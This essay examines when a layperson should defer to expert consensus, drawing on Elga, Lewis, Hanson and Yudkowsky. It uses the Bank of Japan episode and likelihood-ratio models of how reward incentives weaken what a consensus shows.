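# The argument that deference fails where no one is rewarded for answering correctly

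## When to rely on experts: the concepts needed

Deference is adopting a belief because experts hold it, rather than because of one's own assessment of the evidence. Almost everyone defers about almost everything, from the age of the Earth to the right dose of an antibiotic, mostly without noticing. Whether to defer becomes a real question when a layperson reads about a subject for a few months, reaches a conclusion that looks well supported, and then finds that experts disagree with it. He can keep his conclusion, drop it, or move partway towards theirs, and it isn't obvious which he should do.

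Philosophers treat the question of when to rely on experts as a problem about testimony and disagreement. Economists reached a similar problem through financial markets, where the layperson is an amateur investor and the experts are all the people whose trades have already set the price. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky use the economists' approach to argue that people should defer to a consensus only where somebody rewards the experts for being right. They are trying to limit the strong default of deferring to experts.

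### What deferring involves

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives complete deference an exact form with the case of a weather forecaster. If her probability of rain is 60%, the listener's becomes 60% too. In symbols, for any claim H about the weather,

P(H | the forecaster's probability for H is x) = x

where P is the listener's own probability. Someone who defers like this trusts the forecaster's information (she has all the data he has, and more) and also her judgment, meaning the way she gets from data to opinion. A drunk forecaster with excellent data deserves the first kind of trust and not the second. Or suppose her judgment is fine but the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds, and she, not knowing this, puts rain at 5%. It would be silly to copy her 5%, and also silly to ignore her. On Elga's account he should adopt the probability she would give if someone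 told her about the seeding.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable outside idealised cases. If a weather forecaster announced a rain of eggplants, her listeners would conclude she had lost her mind. In practice, then, we usually defer to experts only in part, and the argument is over how much weight to give them.

*Deference to Experts*, by Worsnip, separates two meanings of "expert". The word can mean anyone the public treats as an authority on a subject, or someone with a reliable record of being right about it. Titles and posts are easy to see but don't guarantee reliability. The layperson wants reliability, but to check a record he needs some independent way of knowing the right answers, and if he had that he would have less need of the expert. Worsnip tentatively suggests, as a compromise, trusting people with the public standing of experts unless there are strong reasons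 to think them unreliable.

An expert consensus is the answer on which most of the recognised specialists on a question agree. Recognition is a matter of public standing, so recognised specialists may or may not be reliable. Still, a consensus normally deserves more weight than a single expert does. When one physicist says something that sounds absurd, a listener may reasonably doubt the physicist. When nearly all physicists say it, Worsnip thinks the listener may have to accept it however absurd it sounds, since plenty of true science is counter-intuitive. Worsnip also reports an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer that a layperson should suspend judgment when the experts are split. If the specialists collectively couldn't settle the question with the evidence they have, it is probably very hard, which gives a layperson little reason to trust their own answer.

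### Why deferring usually works

Experts generally know more, and Matheson (2022) observes in *Why Think for Yourself?* that for nearly any question a person might investigate, somebody else is better placed to find the answer. Anyone who mainly wants the right answer will therefore seldom do best by working it out alone.

Experts have also had more time to study the question. Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes someone who has just learned the introductory argument against the minimum wage, which looks like a proof. If a worker's labour is worth less to a firm than the legal minimum, the firm will let him go, and both end up worse off. Lewis cites a poll in which 38 American economists, all of whom know this argument, still divided about evenly on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers, and leaned in favour of the policy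 overall. It is much likelier that they also know things the beginner hasn't learned yet than that they have forgotten the argument.

Averaging would be a reason to defer to experts even if no single expert were better than a layperson. When a crowd guesses the number of sweets in a jar, the average is usually closer to the true number than almost any individual guess. In Lewis's simple model, the guesses scatter around the true number with standard deviation σ, which is roughly how far off a typical guesser is. The average of n guesses has a typical error of σ/√n, because guesses that are too high cancel guesses that are too low. With 10 guessers, the error is about three times smaller than one person's, and with 100, ten times smaller.

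Averaging requires guesses that centre on the truth and err independently. If every guesser looks at the jar through the same distorting glass, averaging won't remove the error they share. Worsnip makes the same point about experts. Someone who merely repeats what another person has said adds no evidence. But experts check some of one another's work before passing it on, so a second expert normally adds some evidence, though less than a fully independent one would.

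### Modesty as the default

Modest epistemology, or modesty for short, is the view that one's own judgment should count for little against the judgment of people equally or better placed to know. Lewis defends a strong form of it, in which a person's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in almost any claim should follow the credences of their peers and superiors on that question, and their own conviction should count no more than any one peer's. In practice, this means finding the relevant experts, believing what they believe if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't.

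His central example is a dispute about a tree. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at judging such things and have told each other everything they think is relevant. Adam's credence that the tree is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. A bystander, Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree but knows that the two are equals, must choose his own credence. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he takes the midpoint, (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6.

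Algebra shows why the midpoint is right for Oliver. Suppose Adam and Beatrice disagree in this way over thousands of trees, and a fraction f of them turn out to be oaks. If each credence is scored by its squared distance from the outcome, with an oak counted as 1 and anything else as 0, then always giving credence c produces an average error of c² − 2cf + f. Adam and Beatrice are equally accurate, so the average error must be the same for c = 0.8 and c = 0.4, which requires f = 0.6. The average error is smallest when c = f, so Oliver's is 0.24 at the midpoint of 0.6, compared with 0.28 for both Adam and Beatrice.

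Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should also move to 0.6, since they know everything Oliver knows about how reliable they are. Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't, but Adam's 0.8 already reflects what he saw, so he would count the leaves twice if he took the average and then raised it because of them. Elga defends much the same rule, which he calls the equal weight view, for people who count each other as peers. Where one party is clearly the better judge, the shared estimate should be closer to that party's. Lewis compares a layperson among specialists to a sundial next to an atomic clock, because once you have read the clock, you learn effectively nothing more about the time from the sundial.

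Lewis concedes that taking the midpoint isn't an exact law, and he illustrates this with a puzzle about two coins. Two people each see a different coin, both coins show heads, and each person reports a probability of one half that both are heads. The average is one half, yet each can now work out that both coins are certainly heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. Each person's report revealed evidence that the other lacked. Adam and Beatrice have already shared their evidence, so they differ only in judgment.

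Lewis still wants people to think about the evidence, and he suggests they keep two credences, one based on their own assessment and one that also takes account of everyone else's views. A researcher can spend years on an unpopular theory that looks 80% likely to her while accepting that, all things considered, she is probably wrong. Reporting the first credence often helps others more, since they can then average it with their own without counting the same opinion twice.

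### The $20 bill on the station floor

The economists' version of modesty starts from the efficient market hypothesis. *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* (Malkiel 2003) defines an efficient financial market as one that does not let investors earn above-average returns without taking above-average risks. Malkiel illustrates this with an old story about a finance professor who tells a student not to bother picking up a $100 bill, because if it were really a $100 bill, it wouldn't be there.

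Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, tells the joke about the $20 bill and asks where the bill is lying. When he asked a group of twenty people whether they had ever found a $20 bill, five said they had, so someone who sees one on a quiet street should pick it up. But a bill that has lain for several hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York is probably fake or glued down.

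How much an observer should doubt a bill on the station floor depends on how many people have walked past it. Suppose only one passer-by in a hundred would notice a real bill and take it. After ten people have gone by, a real bill has about a 90% chance of still being there (0.99¹⁰), so seeing one is not surprising. After a thousand people, the chance is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A bill glued to the floor would still be there in either case. So the observer in the station should doubt the bill, even though his eyesight is good and he can see nothing wrong with it. If many capable people would profit from taking an opportunity, someone has probably taken it already.

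Kellogg Insight's *The Groucho Marx Theory of Efficient Markets* describes how some professional investors in the stock market spend time and money working out what a company is worth. They buy when the shares are too cheap, which pushes the price up towards the company's value, and sell when the shares are too expensive, which pushes it down. None of them needs to care whether prices are accurate, because accuracy is a by-product of their trying to make money.

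Even full-time investors find it hard to beat the market. In *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) found that 67% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 index in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in all of 2025. The funds' fees account for part of that. Only 35% of funds holding small companies outside the United States fell short of their benchmark, but Ganti and colleagues point out that this benchmark was unusually easy to beat and that managers could gain by also holding larger companies. Even so, an amateur who thinks he has spotted an underpriced large American company is probably mistaken.

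A market can be efficient even when its prices are wrong. Malkiel believes that prices were badly wrong during the internet bubble of 1999 and early 2000, but he still considers markets efficient because nobody had a reliable way to profit from such errors beforehand. His definition of efficiency concerns what investors can gain, and only indirectly whether prices are correct.

The same reasoning applies to ideas. Suppose an amateur thinks he has found a cheap way to make a better battery. Many capable people have been looking for one because it would make them rich, so he has reason to suspect a flaw in his idea before anyone has pointed one out. As with the bill on the station floor, the strength of that suspicion depends on how many people could have taken the opportunity and how likely each of them was to do so. If nobody would gain by taking it, that likelihood falls towards zero. A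 real bill would then stay on the floor however many people walked past, so the fact that it is still there would no longer be evidence that it is fake. Other motives, such as curiosity, can keep the likelihood above zero, so the reason for self-distrust may weaken without disappearing. *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, illustrates the difference with two claims a blogger might make. A blogger who claims that IBM's shares are mispriced is up against everyone who would like to make money from the mistake. But a blogger who criticises a central bank might be right even if insiders agree with him, because they may find it difficult to act on what they know.

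### Ownership, incentive for accuracy and feedback

Three conditions do most of the work when people carry this reasoning over from markets to experts.

Ownership means that an identifiable person or institution has the job of answering the question and is accountable for the result. In a block of flats, for example, an inspector has the job of deciding whether the lift is safe. He signs the certificate, and if the cable snaps, investigators will come to him. It may be just as easy to find out whether the lift's humming keeps the third-floor tenants awake, but quite possibly nobody has that job.

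An incentive for accuracy is a reward in money, career or reputation that depends on whether the answer is true. A used-car dealer has one whenever he values a car he might buy. If he guesses too high, he loses money on the resale, and if he guesses too low, the owner sells to someone else. The owner's neighbour also has an opinion about the car's value, but gains and loses nothing either way. Being paid to answer isn't enough to create this incentive. A consultant who charges by the hour earns the same fee whether his answer is right or wrong, although a mistake may later lose him clients.

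Feedback is information that shows people whether their answers were right, soon and clearly enough for them to learn from it. Elga's forecaster gets it every day. She gives a probability of rain for the next day and then sees whether it rains. After a few hundred days, she can check whether it rained on about 60% of the days for which she said 60%. An architect who promises that a timber front will last eighty years will never get feedback on that promise.

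Ownership, incentive and feedback often occur together and are easy to confuse, but one can be present without another. No one is responsible for keeping Microsoft's share price correct, but traders make money by spotting errors in it and learn quickly whether they were right. The price therefore has incentive and feedback behind it without ownership. Yudkowsky presents the Bank of Japan as roughly the opposite case. The bank alone controls the country's money supply, so it clearly owns the question of how much money to create, but its governors receive no bonus when the economy does better. A commuter who guesses each morning whether his bus will be late gets excellent feedback, though nobody asked him to guess and nobody pays him for it. A prize for the best forecast of the world's population in 2100 would reward accuracy but give most of today's forecasters no feedback, since they will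 be dead before anyone can award it.

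## The argument step by step

Hanson and Yudkowsky made most of the case that a consensus is weaker when no one is rewarded for answering correctly. Hanson wrote about universities in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990, published in a journal in 1995). He wanted to build a consensus that people could trust. In 2017 Yudkowsky extended the argument to central banks, medicine and much else, and wanted to know when to stop trusting an existing consensus.

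### Hanson's betting markets for science

Hanson complains that universities tend to reward academics for being popular rather than for being right. He counts work as right if it is on the right track, even if it is not literally correct. A researcher's publications, grants and tenure depend on what other specialists think of the work today, and very little on whether it later proves correct. The specialists who review a paper or a grant proposal risk nothing if they misjudge it. Hanson grants that colleagues think better of someone whose odd idea turned out to be true. But odd ideas are hard to publish, and being proved right later is little help to an academic who has already failed to get tenure.

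One of Hanson's examples is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 with a good deal of evidence. Other scientists called it impossible, and Wegener died an outcast in 1930. Geologists accepted the theory in the 1960s. Hanson suspects that some of Wegener's peers found it plausible but thought saying so would hurt their careers. If he is right, the consensus in 1930 partly reflected what scientists felt safe saying.

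Hanson's remedy is to let people bet. A bank could sell a pair of coupons for $10, one paying $10 if it rains on Monday and the other paying $10 if it doesn't. The bank pays out $10 either way, so it takes no risk. The buyer can then sell either coupon. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, that price implies a 32% chance of rain. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% values the coupon at $5, so he expects to gain $1.80 on each one he buys, and his buying pushes the price up towards his estimate.

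The same coupons work for a scientific claim if someone agrees to judge it later. Wegener could have offered to bet on his theory at odds that implied a 20% chance it would be vindicated within a century. If his critics had ignored him, the 20% would have stood, and to lower it they would have had to bet their own money. If the evidence had slowly turned his way, the price would have risen, and Wegener or his children could have sold their coupons at a profit.

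Hanson calls the result an "honest consensus" in his subtitle, and he wants journalists and policymakers to treat the market price as the current expert view. He discusses more than thirty objections, including the worry that scientific questions take too long to settle. He doesn't advise amateurs to rely on their own judgment in the meantime. He writes that traders should bet only if they honestly think they know better than the other traders, and that most people who play the commodity markets lose their stake and quit within a year.

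### What makes a share price trustworthy

Yudkowsky's argument starts with the short-term relative prices of large companies' shares, which *Inadequacy and Modesty* picks out as the best estimates that modern civilisation produces. He gives several reasons for this. Employers offer millions of dollars to recruit people with physics doctorates, and they pay far more to those who outperform. Feedback is fast and frequent. Anyone who finds a systematic error of 1% can make a billion dollars by trading on it, and those trades correct the price. Thousands of people are free to try, and nobody can veto them.

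He limits the claim to the "short-term" because feedback is fast there, and to prices "relative to one another" because firms usually grade their share traders against the stock market as a whole. He is much less sure that shares in general are priced correctly relative to bonds, because although many of the same clever people work on that question, they have less to gain from answering it accurately.

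The three conditions are ownership, incentive and feedback, but in a market the freedom to correct an error takes the place of ownership. Ownership therefore can't be strictly necessary. It seems to be enough that someone who notices an error can correct it, either because the question is his job or because the market is open to anyone with money.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky calls a price efficient relative to a particular person when that person can't predict its average movement, even if they expect it to move. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10 and a 20% chance of falling by $15, and otherwise stays where it is. The expected change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15 = 0, so an investor who knows these odds can't expect to profit from them.

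A market is inexploitable when no one can gain more of a contested resource, such as money, by spotting its errors. Efficient markets are inexploitable, but so are some markets with badly wrong prices. Yudkowsky's example is housing. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back after the price has fallen, but nobody can do that with a particular house.

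He imagines a town called Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale. Some 20,000 people believe that prices there can only go up. Another 10,000, all professional investors, think that the local shale-oil business may collapse and bring house prices down. The believers bid against one another until half of them give up. The professionals can refuse to buy, but they can't bet on a fall, so their opinion has little effect on the price, which stays too high even though thousands of people know it is.

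The error runs only one way. If a house in Boomville went on sale for much less than it was worth, any of the professionals could buy it, so bargains would be rare. A family thinking of moving there may therefore do well to trust its own doubts about the price. It will save money by staying away, though it can't get rich from having been right. (Malkiel's definition of an efficient market comes closer to what Yudkowsky means by inexploitable.)

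A system is inadequate if it fails to turn its resources into a widely wanted result even though a way to do so is known or could be found. Yudkowsky states adequacy as a rate. For example, part of a health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken the obvious opportunities to save lives that cheaply. The people in an inadequate system may still be working extremely hard. In his model of academic research, researchers compete for citations and funders compete for prestige, so no one does a project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige.

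So an outsider who knows a better way can't assume that the system will reward him for it. Sometimes he can still use it at home, as Yudkowsky did when he hung well over a hundred light bulbs in his flat to treat his wife's winter depression. These distinctions also answer the natural question of why someone who claims to know better than the experts isn't rich. That is a very good question if his claim is about a share price, but if it is about house prices in Boomville or a government policy, he may be right and have no way to profit.

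### The six steps

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky writes the argument out as a proof, but the following version captures what readers usually take from them.

1. A consensus is evidence for an answer to the degree that the process behind it responds to the truth.
2. A process responds to the truth reliably only where there is ownership, an incentive for accuracy and feedback.
3. On some question Q, at least one of these is missing.
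4. So the consensus on Q is weak evidence.
5. A careful outsider can do at least as well on Q as the experts.
6. So the outsider may rely on his own judgment about Q.

Step 1 is hard to deny. If a panel of judges would have given the same verdict whatever the facts were, we can't learn anything about the facts from the verdict. Step 2 is a claim about how institutions behave, and the argument depends mostly on it. It is too strict as stated, because share prices have no owner. It would need to allow open competition as a substitute for an owner.

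Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. If the experts' answer is weak evidence, that doesn't make the outsider's answer any better. If nobody finds out whether the experts were right, nobody will find out whether the outsider was right either. Yudkowsky knows that the step needs more support, and he looks for it in the quality of particular arguments and the track records of the people making them.

### Two readings

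Step 4 also leaves open how weak the experts' agreement is as evidence. On a strong reading, people should defer only where experts are rewarded for being right, and the reward can be money, career advancement or reputation. On a weak reading, people should just defer less where there is no such reward. The strong reading makes the rest of the argument easy, because if the experts' agreement counts for almost nothing, a careful outsider doesn't need to be very good to match them. On the weak reading, the outsider has to estimate how much to discount their agreement, and he may find that their knowledge still outweighs his.

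Hanson's wording fits the weak reading. He writes that current institutions "may" hinder progress and that they "seem less than ideal", and he gives academia some of the credit for four centuries of impressive science. He makes an exception for the most experimental fields, "where feedback is direct and frequent". There he expects people who are disliked but usually right to earn a good reputation informally, without a betting market. So in his view, good feedback can at least partly make up for flaws in the formal rewards.

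Yudkowsky is harder to classify because his tone is stronger than his claim. He says he will "kneel in true humility" before the stock market's prices, and in an imagined dialogue about whether he knows better than the Bank of Japan, he answers "Yep". But he draws only a modest conclusion from the Bank's governors not being paid for good results. He writes that it would be "no surprise if they were competent", and not much of a surprise if they weren't. On the strong reading, competence should have surprised him. He instead holds that the missing reward removes a reason to assume the governors must be right, and he then feels free to take the economic arguments at face value.

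This is the weak reading, although he moves rather quickly from it to confidence. He does warn that anyone who relaxes their self-doubt even slightly can invent an inadequacy story about almost anything, and that finding one thing to mock in a field doesn't show that the field is inadequate.

Yudkowsky once fell for such a story himself. Physicists were looking for the Higgs boson, a particle their theories predicted, and had ruled out 90% of the masses it might have. He had been reading attacks on string theory and wondered how solid theoretical physics was, so he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would ever find the particle. Physicists later found it in the remaining 10%.

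Yudkowsky could have taken even that bet without much distrust of physicists. If he had started out 90% sure that the particle existed, as they predicted, and thought it equally likely to be anywhere in the range, his probability would have fallen to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%, by the time of the bet.

### The Bank of Japan

The best-known example of the argument began with a footnote. Yudkowsky was estimating how fast a fully developed economy grows, and he left out Japan because he considered its monetary policy "utterly deranged". A friend, whom he calls John, asked how he could claim to know that. Japan's slow growth might have had other causes, since its population was ageing and shrinking, relatively few of its women had jobs, and it regulated its product markets heavily. John also pointed out that macroeconomists have limited data and a poor record of prediction. And he had seen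 Yudkowsky adopt unorthodox views, for instance about the causes of obesity, that turned out to be badly wrong.

Yudkowsky criticized the Bank of Japan for creating too little money, as economists had for years. Bernanke (1999), then a Princeton professor and later chair of the US Federal Reserve, called the Bank's paralysis "largely self-induced" in *Japanese Monetary Policy*. Japan's real GDP, its output adjusted for price changes, had grown by nearly 3.8% a year from the start of the 1980s to the end of 1991, and then by less than 0.9% a year until 1999. Overall prices had hardly moved during those last eight years.

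Bernanke uses an imaginary borrower to explain the damage flat prices can do. The borrower took out a loan in 1991, with land as security. He expected inflation of 2.5% a year and land prices that rose by 5% a year, and he got neither. If he still had the loan in 1999, his debt was 22% larger in real terms than he had expected, and his land was worth 42% less. He would have struggled to borrow more, and his bank, left with a bad loan, might have struggled to lend to anyone else.

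The Bank's defenders replied that it had already cut its interest rate to zero and could do no more. Bernanke thought it could still print yen to buy foreign assets or pay for a tax cut. He argued that if printing money never raised prices or weakened the yen, the Bank could keep printing until it owned everything foreigners had to sell. Since that can't happen, enough printing must raise prices or weaken the yen.

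In that paper Bernanke calls himself "this outsider", but he was an outsider only to the Bank. He and the other critics belonged to the profession that people normally consult about monetary policy. Ball (2012), in *Ben Bernanke and the Zero Bound*, names Paul Krugman and Lars Svensson among the many economists abroad who urged the Bank to do more. Yudkowsky says that he did not work out the better policy on his own. He relied on economists who wrote blogs, above all Scott Sumner, so he was choosing a side in a dispute between credentialed economists.

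Yudkowsky may not even have been choosing the less popular side. Bernanke said in 1999 that he tended to agree with "the conventional wisdom" that very poor monetary policy had caused much of Japan's trouble. A modest person who followed Lewis's advice and looked up what most specialists believed might well have agreed with Yudkowsky. In this case an outsider disagreed with a powerful institution, which is easier than disagreeing with an expert consensus.

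If the critics were right, the Bank was wasting trillions of dollars, by Yudkowsky's estimate. He doesn't find this surprising, because no one was passing up money they could have made for themselves. Investors had already marked down Japanese shares to reflect the mistake, so an outsider who noticed it couldn't profit by selling them short. Only the governors could change the policy, and they would not have been paid more for doing so. The government pressed the Bank to change it, but the Bank refused. Yudkowsky calls this situation both inexploitable and inadequate.

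This explains how a mistake could last, but not why the Bank made this particular one. Governors who gained nothing either way might just as easily have printed too much money. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that central bankers care mostly about prestige, and that their peers admire tight money and laugh at loose money. He illustrates the idea with a governor's payoff table, using made-up numbers.

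| | Economy booms | Economy collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Low money supply | +10 | 0 |
| High money supply | +10 | −10 |

We can use these numbers to calculate how far a governor's interests could differ from his country's. Let q be the chance of a boom if the money supply is low, and p the chance if it is high. The governor expects 10q points from keeping it low and 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points from raising it, so he prefers to raise it only if p is greater than (1 + q)/2. If a low money supply has a 20% chance of producing a boom, a high one needs more than a 60% chance before he will risk it. He would therefore keep the money supply low even if raising it would increase Japan's chance of a boom from 20% to 55%, a large benefit to the country.

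Alexander's table doesn't quite fit the claim that nobody rewarded the governors for results, since they get ten points for a boom. They have an incentive to be accurate, but it is distorted because their peers forgive one kind of failure and punish the other. If something like this is true of real central bankers, we need to know which mistakes carry little penalty, as well as whether a reward exists.

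Bernanke's later career points to a different explanation. He became a Federal Reserve governor in 2002, and Ball documents that he was still urging Japan to take bold measures in May 2003. In June the Federal Reserve's staff gave its policy committee a much more cautious briefing, and by July Bernanke's own writing was similarly cautious. Ball suggests that Bernanke went along with what looked like the majority view, and that his quiet personality made this more likely. Ball can't observe Bernanke's reasons, and he takes no side on which policy was better. But if Ball is right, a committee's habits can change what an expert says even when his rewards stay the same.

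### The 2013 test and its correction

Critics of a government rarely see their advice tried, but less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank of Japan announced that it would try to double the money supply. The bank had a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and Japan's new prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had campaigned on monetary policy. Yudkowsky mentions no change in how Japan paid the bank's governors. An election and a new appointment seem to have been enough, which fits his view that an institution can act competently without being rewarded for it.

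Yudkowsky reports that Japan's real GDP then grew by 2.3%, after a downward trend, and he takes this to show how far below capacity the economy had been running. He expects a modest reader to object that the test was unfair, because a government will only try the most respectable of an outsider's ideas. That objection is reasonable, and he doesn't really answer it. He replies that his thesis was about the Bank, and that nobody should be surprised when professional economists make this kind of mistake.

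The growth figure was a bigger problem. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, compared Yudkowsky's account with official data. Japan's real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the worldwide recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change of trend after Kuroda took over, and no clear effect on unemployment. The Bank also failed to get the 2% inflation it wanted. Prices showed no sustained increase until 2022, apart from a brief jump in 2014 that Barnett attributes to a rise in sales tax. Barnett's complaint is that Yudkowsky used the episode as one of his two main examples of knowing better than experts, and got it wrong. He doesn't think the Bank was wrong to print more money.

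Sumner, the economist whom Yudkowsky had trusted, then commented on Barnett's post. He thought the new policy had raised real GDP, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, since in the long run the amount of money in an economy doesn't affect how much it produces. He saw good evidence of a temporary benefit. Share prices had responded, unemployment had fallen well below its level in the 2006 boom, and growth had held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after an earlier one in the 1990s. Japan's working-age population was also growing more slowly than before, so an unchanged growth rate could hide an improvement. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

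Bank of Japan staff have since used economic models to simulate Japan without the easing of 2013 and later years. They estimated that the easing had raised the level of real GDP by 0.9% to 1.3% on average up to the autumn of 2020. The Bank's later review of its policies put the effect at 1.3% to 1.8%, according to the Reuters journalist Kihara. Ueda (2024), speaking as the Bank's governor in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, says that these measures raised activity and prices "to some extent". The Bank was assessing its own policies, and economists quoted in Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) complained that it had not examined the side effects closely enough.

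Japan's output in 2013 was roughly $5 trillion, so a gain of 1.3% to 1.8% comes to between $65 billion and $90 billion a year. At that rate, it would take between eleven and fifteen years to reach $1 trillion. The earlier policy may still have cost more than the later one recovered. Bernanke calculated that if Japan had grown by 2.5% a year from the end of 1991, its output in 1999 would have been 13.6% higher, although he blamed some of the shortfall on other problems, such as those of the banks. Because inflation stayed so low, a defender of Yudkowsky can say that the Bank never printed enough to test the theory properly. If so, the events of 2013 can't confirm the theory either.

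The correction doesn't affect the point about incentives, which never depended on how fast Japan grew. The general direction of the criticism also still holds, because the Bank itself now believes looser money helped.

Step 5, that a careful outsider can do at least as well as the experts, is less well supported. Yudkowsky chose his economists sensibly, and they may well have been right. But he overstated how much was at stake, at least according to Sumner, and he was wrong about whether Japan's real GDP had been falling, which anyone could have looked up.

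## How much a consensus shows when rewards shape what experts say

Steps 1 to 4 of the argument lead to the claim that a consensus is weak evidence wherever ownership, incentive or feedback is missing. How weak it is depends on what the experts would have said if the truth had been different, and basic probability theory is enough to quantify this.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a used car, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes. A buyer asks whether the car has a hidden fault, and the seller says no. The seller wants the sale and would say no either way, so the buyer learns next to nothing. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if a claim is true than if it is false. This seller is certain to say no whether the car is sound or faulty, so his answer has a ratio of 1. A "no" from a seller who admitted half of all faults would have a ratio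 of 1/0.5 = 2.

To use the ratio, the buyer multiplies his odds by it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If he started with odds of 4 to 1 that the car was sound, the scrupulous seller's answer raises those odds to 8 to 1, so his probability goes from 80% to about 89%. The first seller's answer leaves it at 80%.

The likelihood ratio for a consensus is the probability that the experts would agree on an answer if it were right, divided by the probability that they would agree on it if it were wrong. When their errors are independent, this equals the product of their individual ratios.

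### When one answer pays

Suppose some toxicologists have to judge whether a food additive is safe or dangerous. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. With probability λ (the Greek letter lambda) she reports what her evidence suggests. Otherwise she says "safe", because that is the answer that brings in the next contract. Then

P(she says "safe" if it is safe) = 0.7λ + (1 − λ)

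P(she says "safe" if it is dangerous) = 0.3λ + (1 − λ)

If every toxicologist reports her evidence, λ is 1 and each "safe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Ten independent verdicts have a combined ratio of about 4,800. If only a fifth of reports reflect the evidence, λ is 0.2, the ratio for each verdict falls to 0.94/0.86 = 1.09, and ten have a combined ratio of about 2.4. Ten toxicologists who mostly say what is rewarded therefore provide about as much evidence as one who reports her evidence. A reader who was 50% confident that the substance was safe should be about 71% confident after hearing all ten.

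At λ = 0 the ratio is exactly 1, so the consensus is no evidence either way, and the reader should keep his prior, the probability he gave before he heard from any expert. If he had good reason to think the additive 90% likely to be safe, he should still think so. The arithmetic doesn't support going from "they would say that anyway" to "so it's probably false", though people easily do. A "safe" verdict would count in favour of danger only if toxicologists said "safe" more often about dangerous additives than about safe ones. That could happen, for instance if only the makers of dangerous additives paid for reassurance, but anyone who believes it needs separate evidence.

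The model also doesn't set a value for λ. Step 2 of the argument amounts to the claim that λ is low wherever nobody rewards accuracy. But a conscientious toxicologist may report her evidence without any reward, so a missing incentive is a reason to suspect that λ is low but doesn't establish that it is.

### When neither answer pays

Without the contracts, nobody gains from either answer, and a toxicologist who doesn't bother to look at her evidence tosses a coin. At λ = 0.2, a toxicologist says "safe" with probability 0.54 if the additive is safe and 0.46 if it is dangerous, a ratio of 1.17. Ten "safe" verdicts give a combined ratio of about 5.

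| λ | Others say "safe": one verdict | Others say "safe": ten verdicts | Others toss a coin: one verdict | Others toss a coin: ten verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 4,800 | 2.33 | 4,800 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 15 | 1.50 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 2.4 | 1.17 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gap widens with more experts. At λ = 0.2, a hundred unanimous, independent verdicts have a ratio of about nine million if the careless experts toss coins, and about 7,300 if they all say "safe". The second ratio is lower because the contracts push every careless answer towards "safe", while coin tosses fall on both sides and cancel out.

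The figure of nine million is rather artificial, though, because a hundred people who mostly toss coins will practically never all agree. If the additive is safe, about 54 of them will say so and 46 won't. Opposite verdicts cancel, which leaves a margin of eight and a ratio of 1.17⁸, or about 3.6. With a thousand experts, the typical split is 540 to 460 and the ratio is about 370,000. A large field of careless people can therefore still reach the right answer, but only by a slim majority.

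The simplest version of the argument, that nobody rewards experts for being right, doesn't explain why they agree. When no one gains from either answer and people don't try very hard, we should expect their answers to differ. If the experts nevertheless agree, the cause may be the evidence, a textbook they all read, or fear of annoying their colleagues.

### Testimony against interest

A toxicologist who says "dangerous" when she would be rewarded for saying "safe" must have got that answer from her evidence. The probability that she says it is 0.7λ if the additive is dangerous and 0.3λ if it is safe. The λ cancels when we divide the two, so the ratio is 2.33 in favour of danger however corrupt the field is. Lawyers and historians give extra weight to testimony against the speaker's own interest for much the same reason.

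At λ = 0.2, one such dissenter outweighs nine colleagues who say "safe". Suppose a hundred toxicologists vote, and 90 say "safe" while 10 say "dangerous". We should expect about 6 dissenters if the additive is safe and about 14 if it is dangerous. Ten dissenters are about 1.6 times as probable if it is dangerous, so the vote is weak evidence of danger despite the large majority for "safe".

If λ is 0.5, however, we should expect 15 dissenters even if the additive is safe, and 35 if it is dangerous. The same vote then favours safety by about six million to one. The reader's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how freely he thinks toxicologists speak, which is what he is least able to observe. If he dislikes the consensus, he will be tempted to assume the lower value of λ.

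Dissenters may also have rewards of their own. A rival manufacturer might pay them to raise an alarm, or a publisher might pay for an exposé. If 20% of toxicologists report their evidence, 10% always say "dangerous" and 70% always say "safe", the ratio of a "dangerous" verdict drops to 0.24/0.16 = 1.5. Dissenters are also easy to find in a big field. Among a thousand toxicologists at λ = 0.2, about 60 would call a perfectly safe additive dangerous, purely because their evidence misled them. A documentary could interview only those 60, and a viewer who didn't consider the other 940 would be badly misinformed.

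### When experts share an error

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the experts err independently. People who merely repeat someone else's view, like the guru's followers Goldman imagines in *Experts* (2001), each have a ratio of 1.

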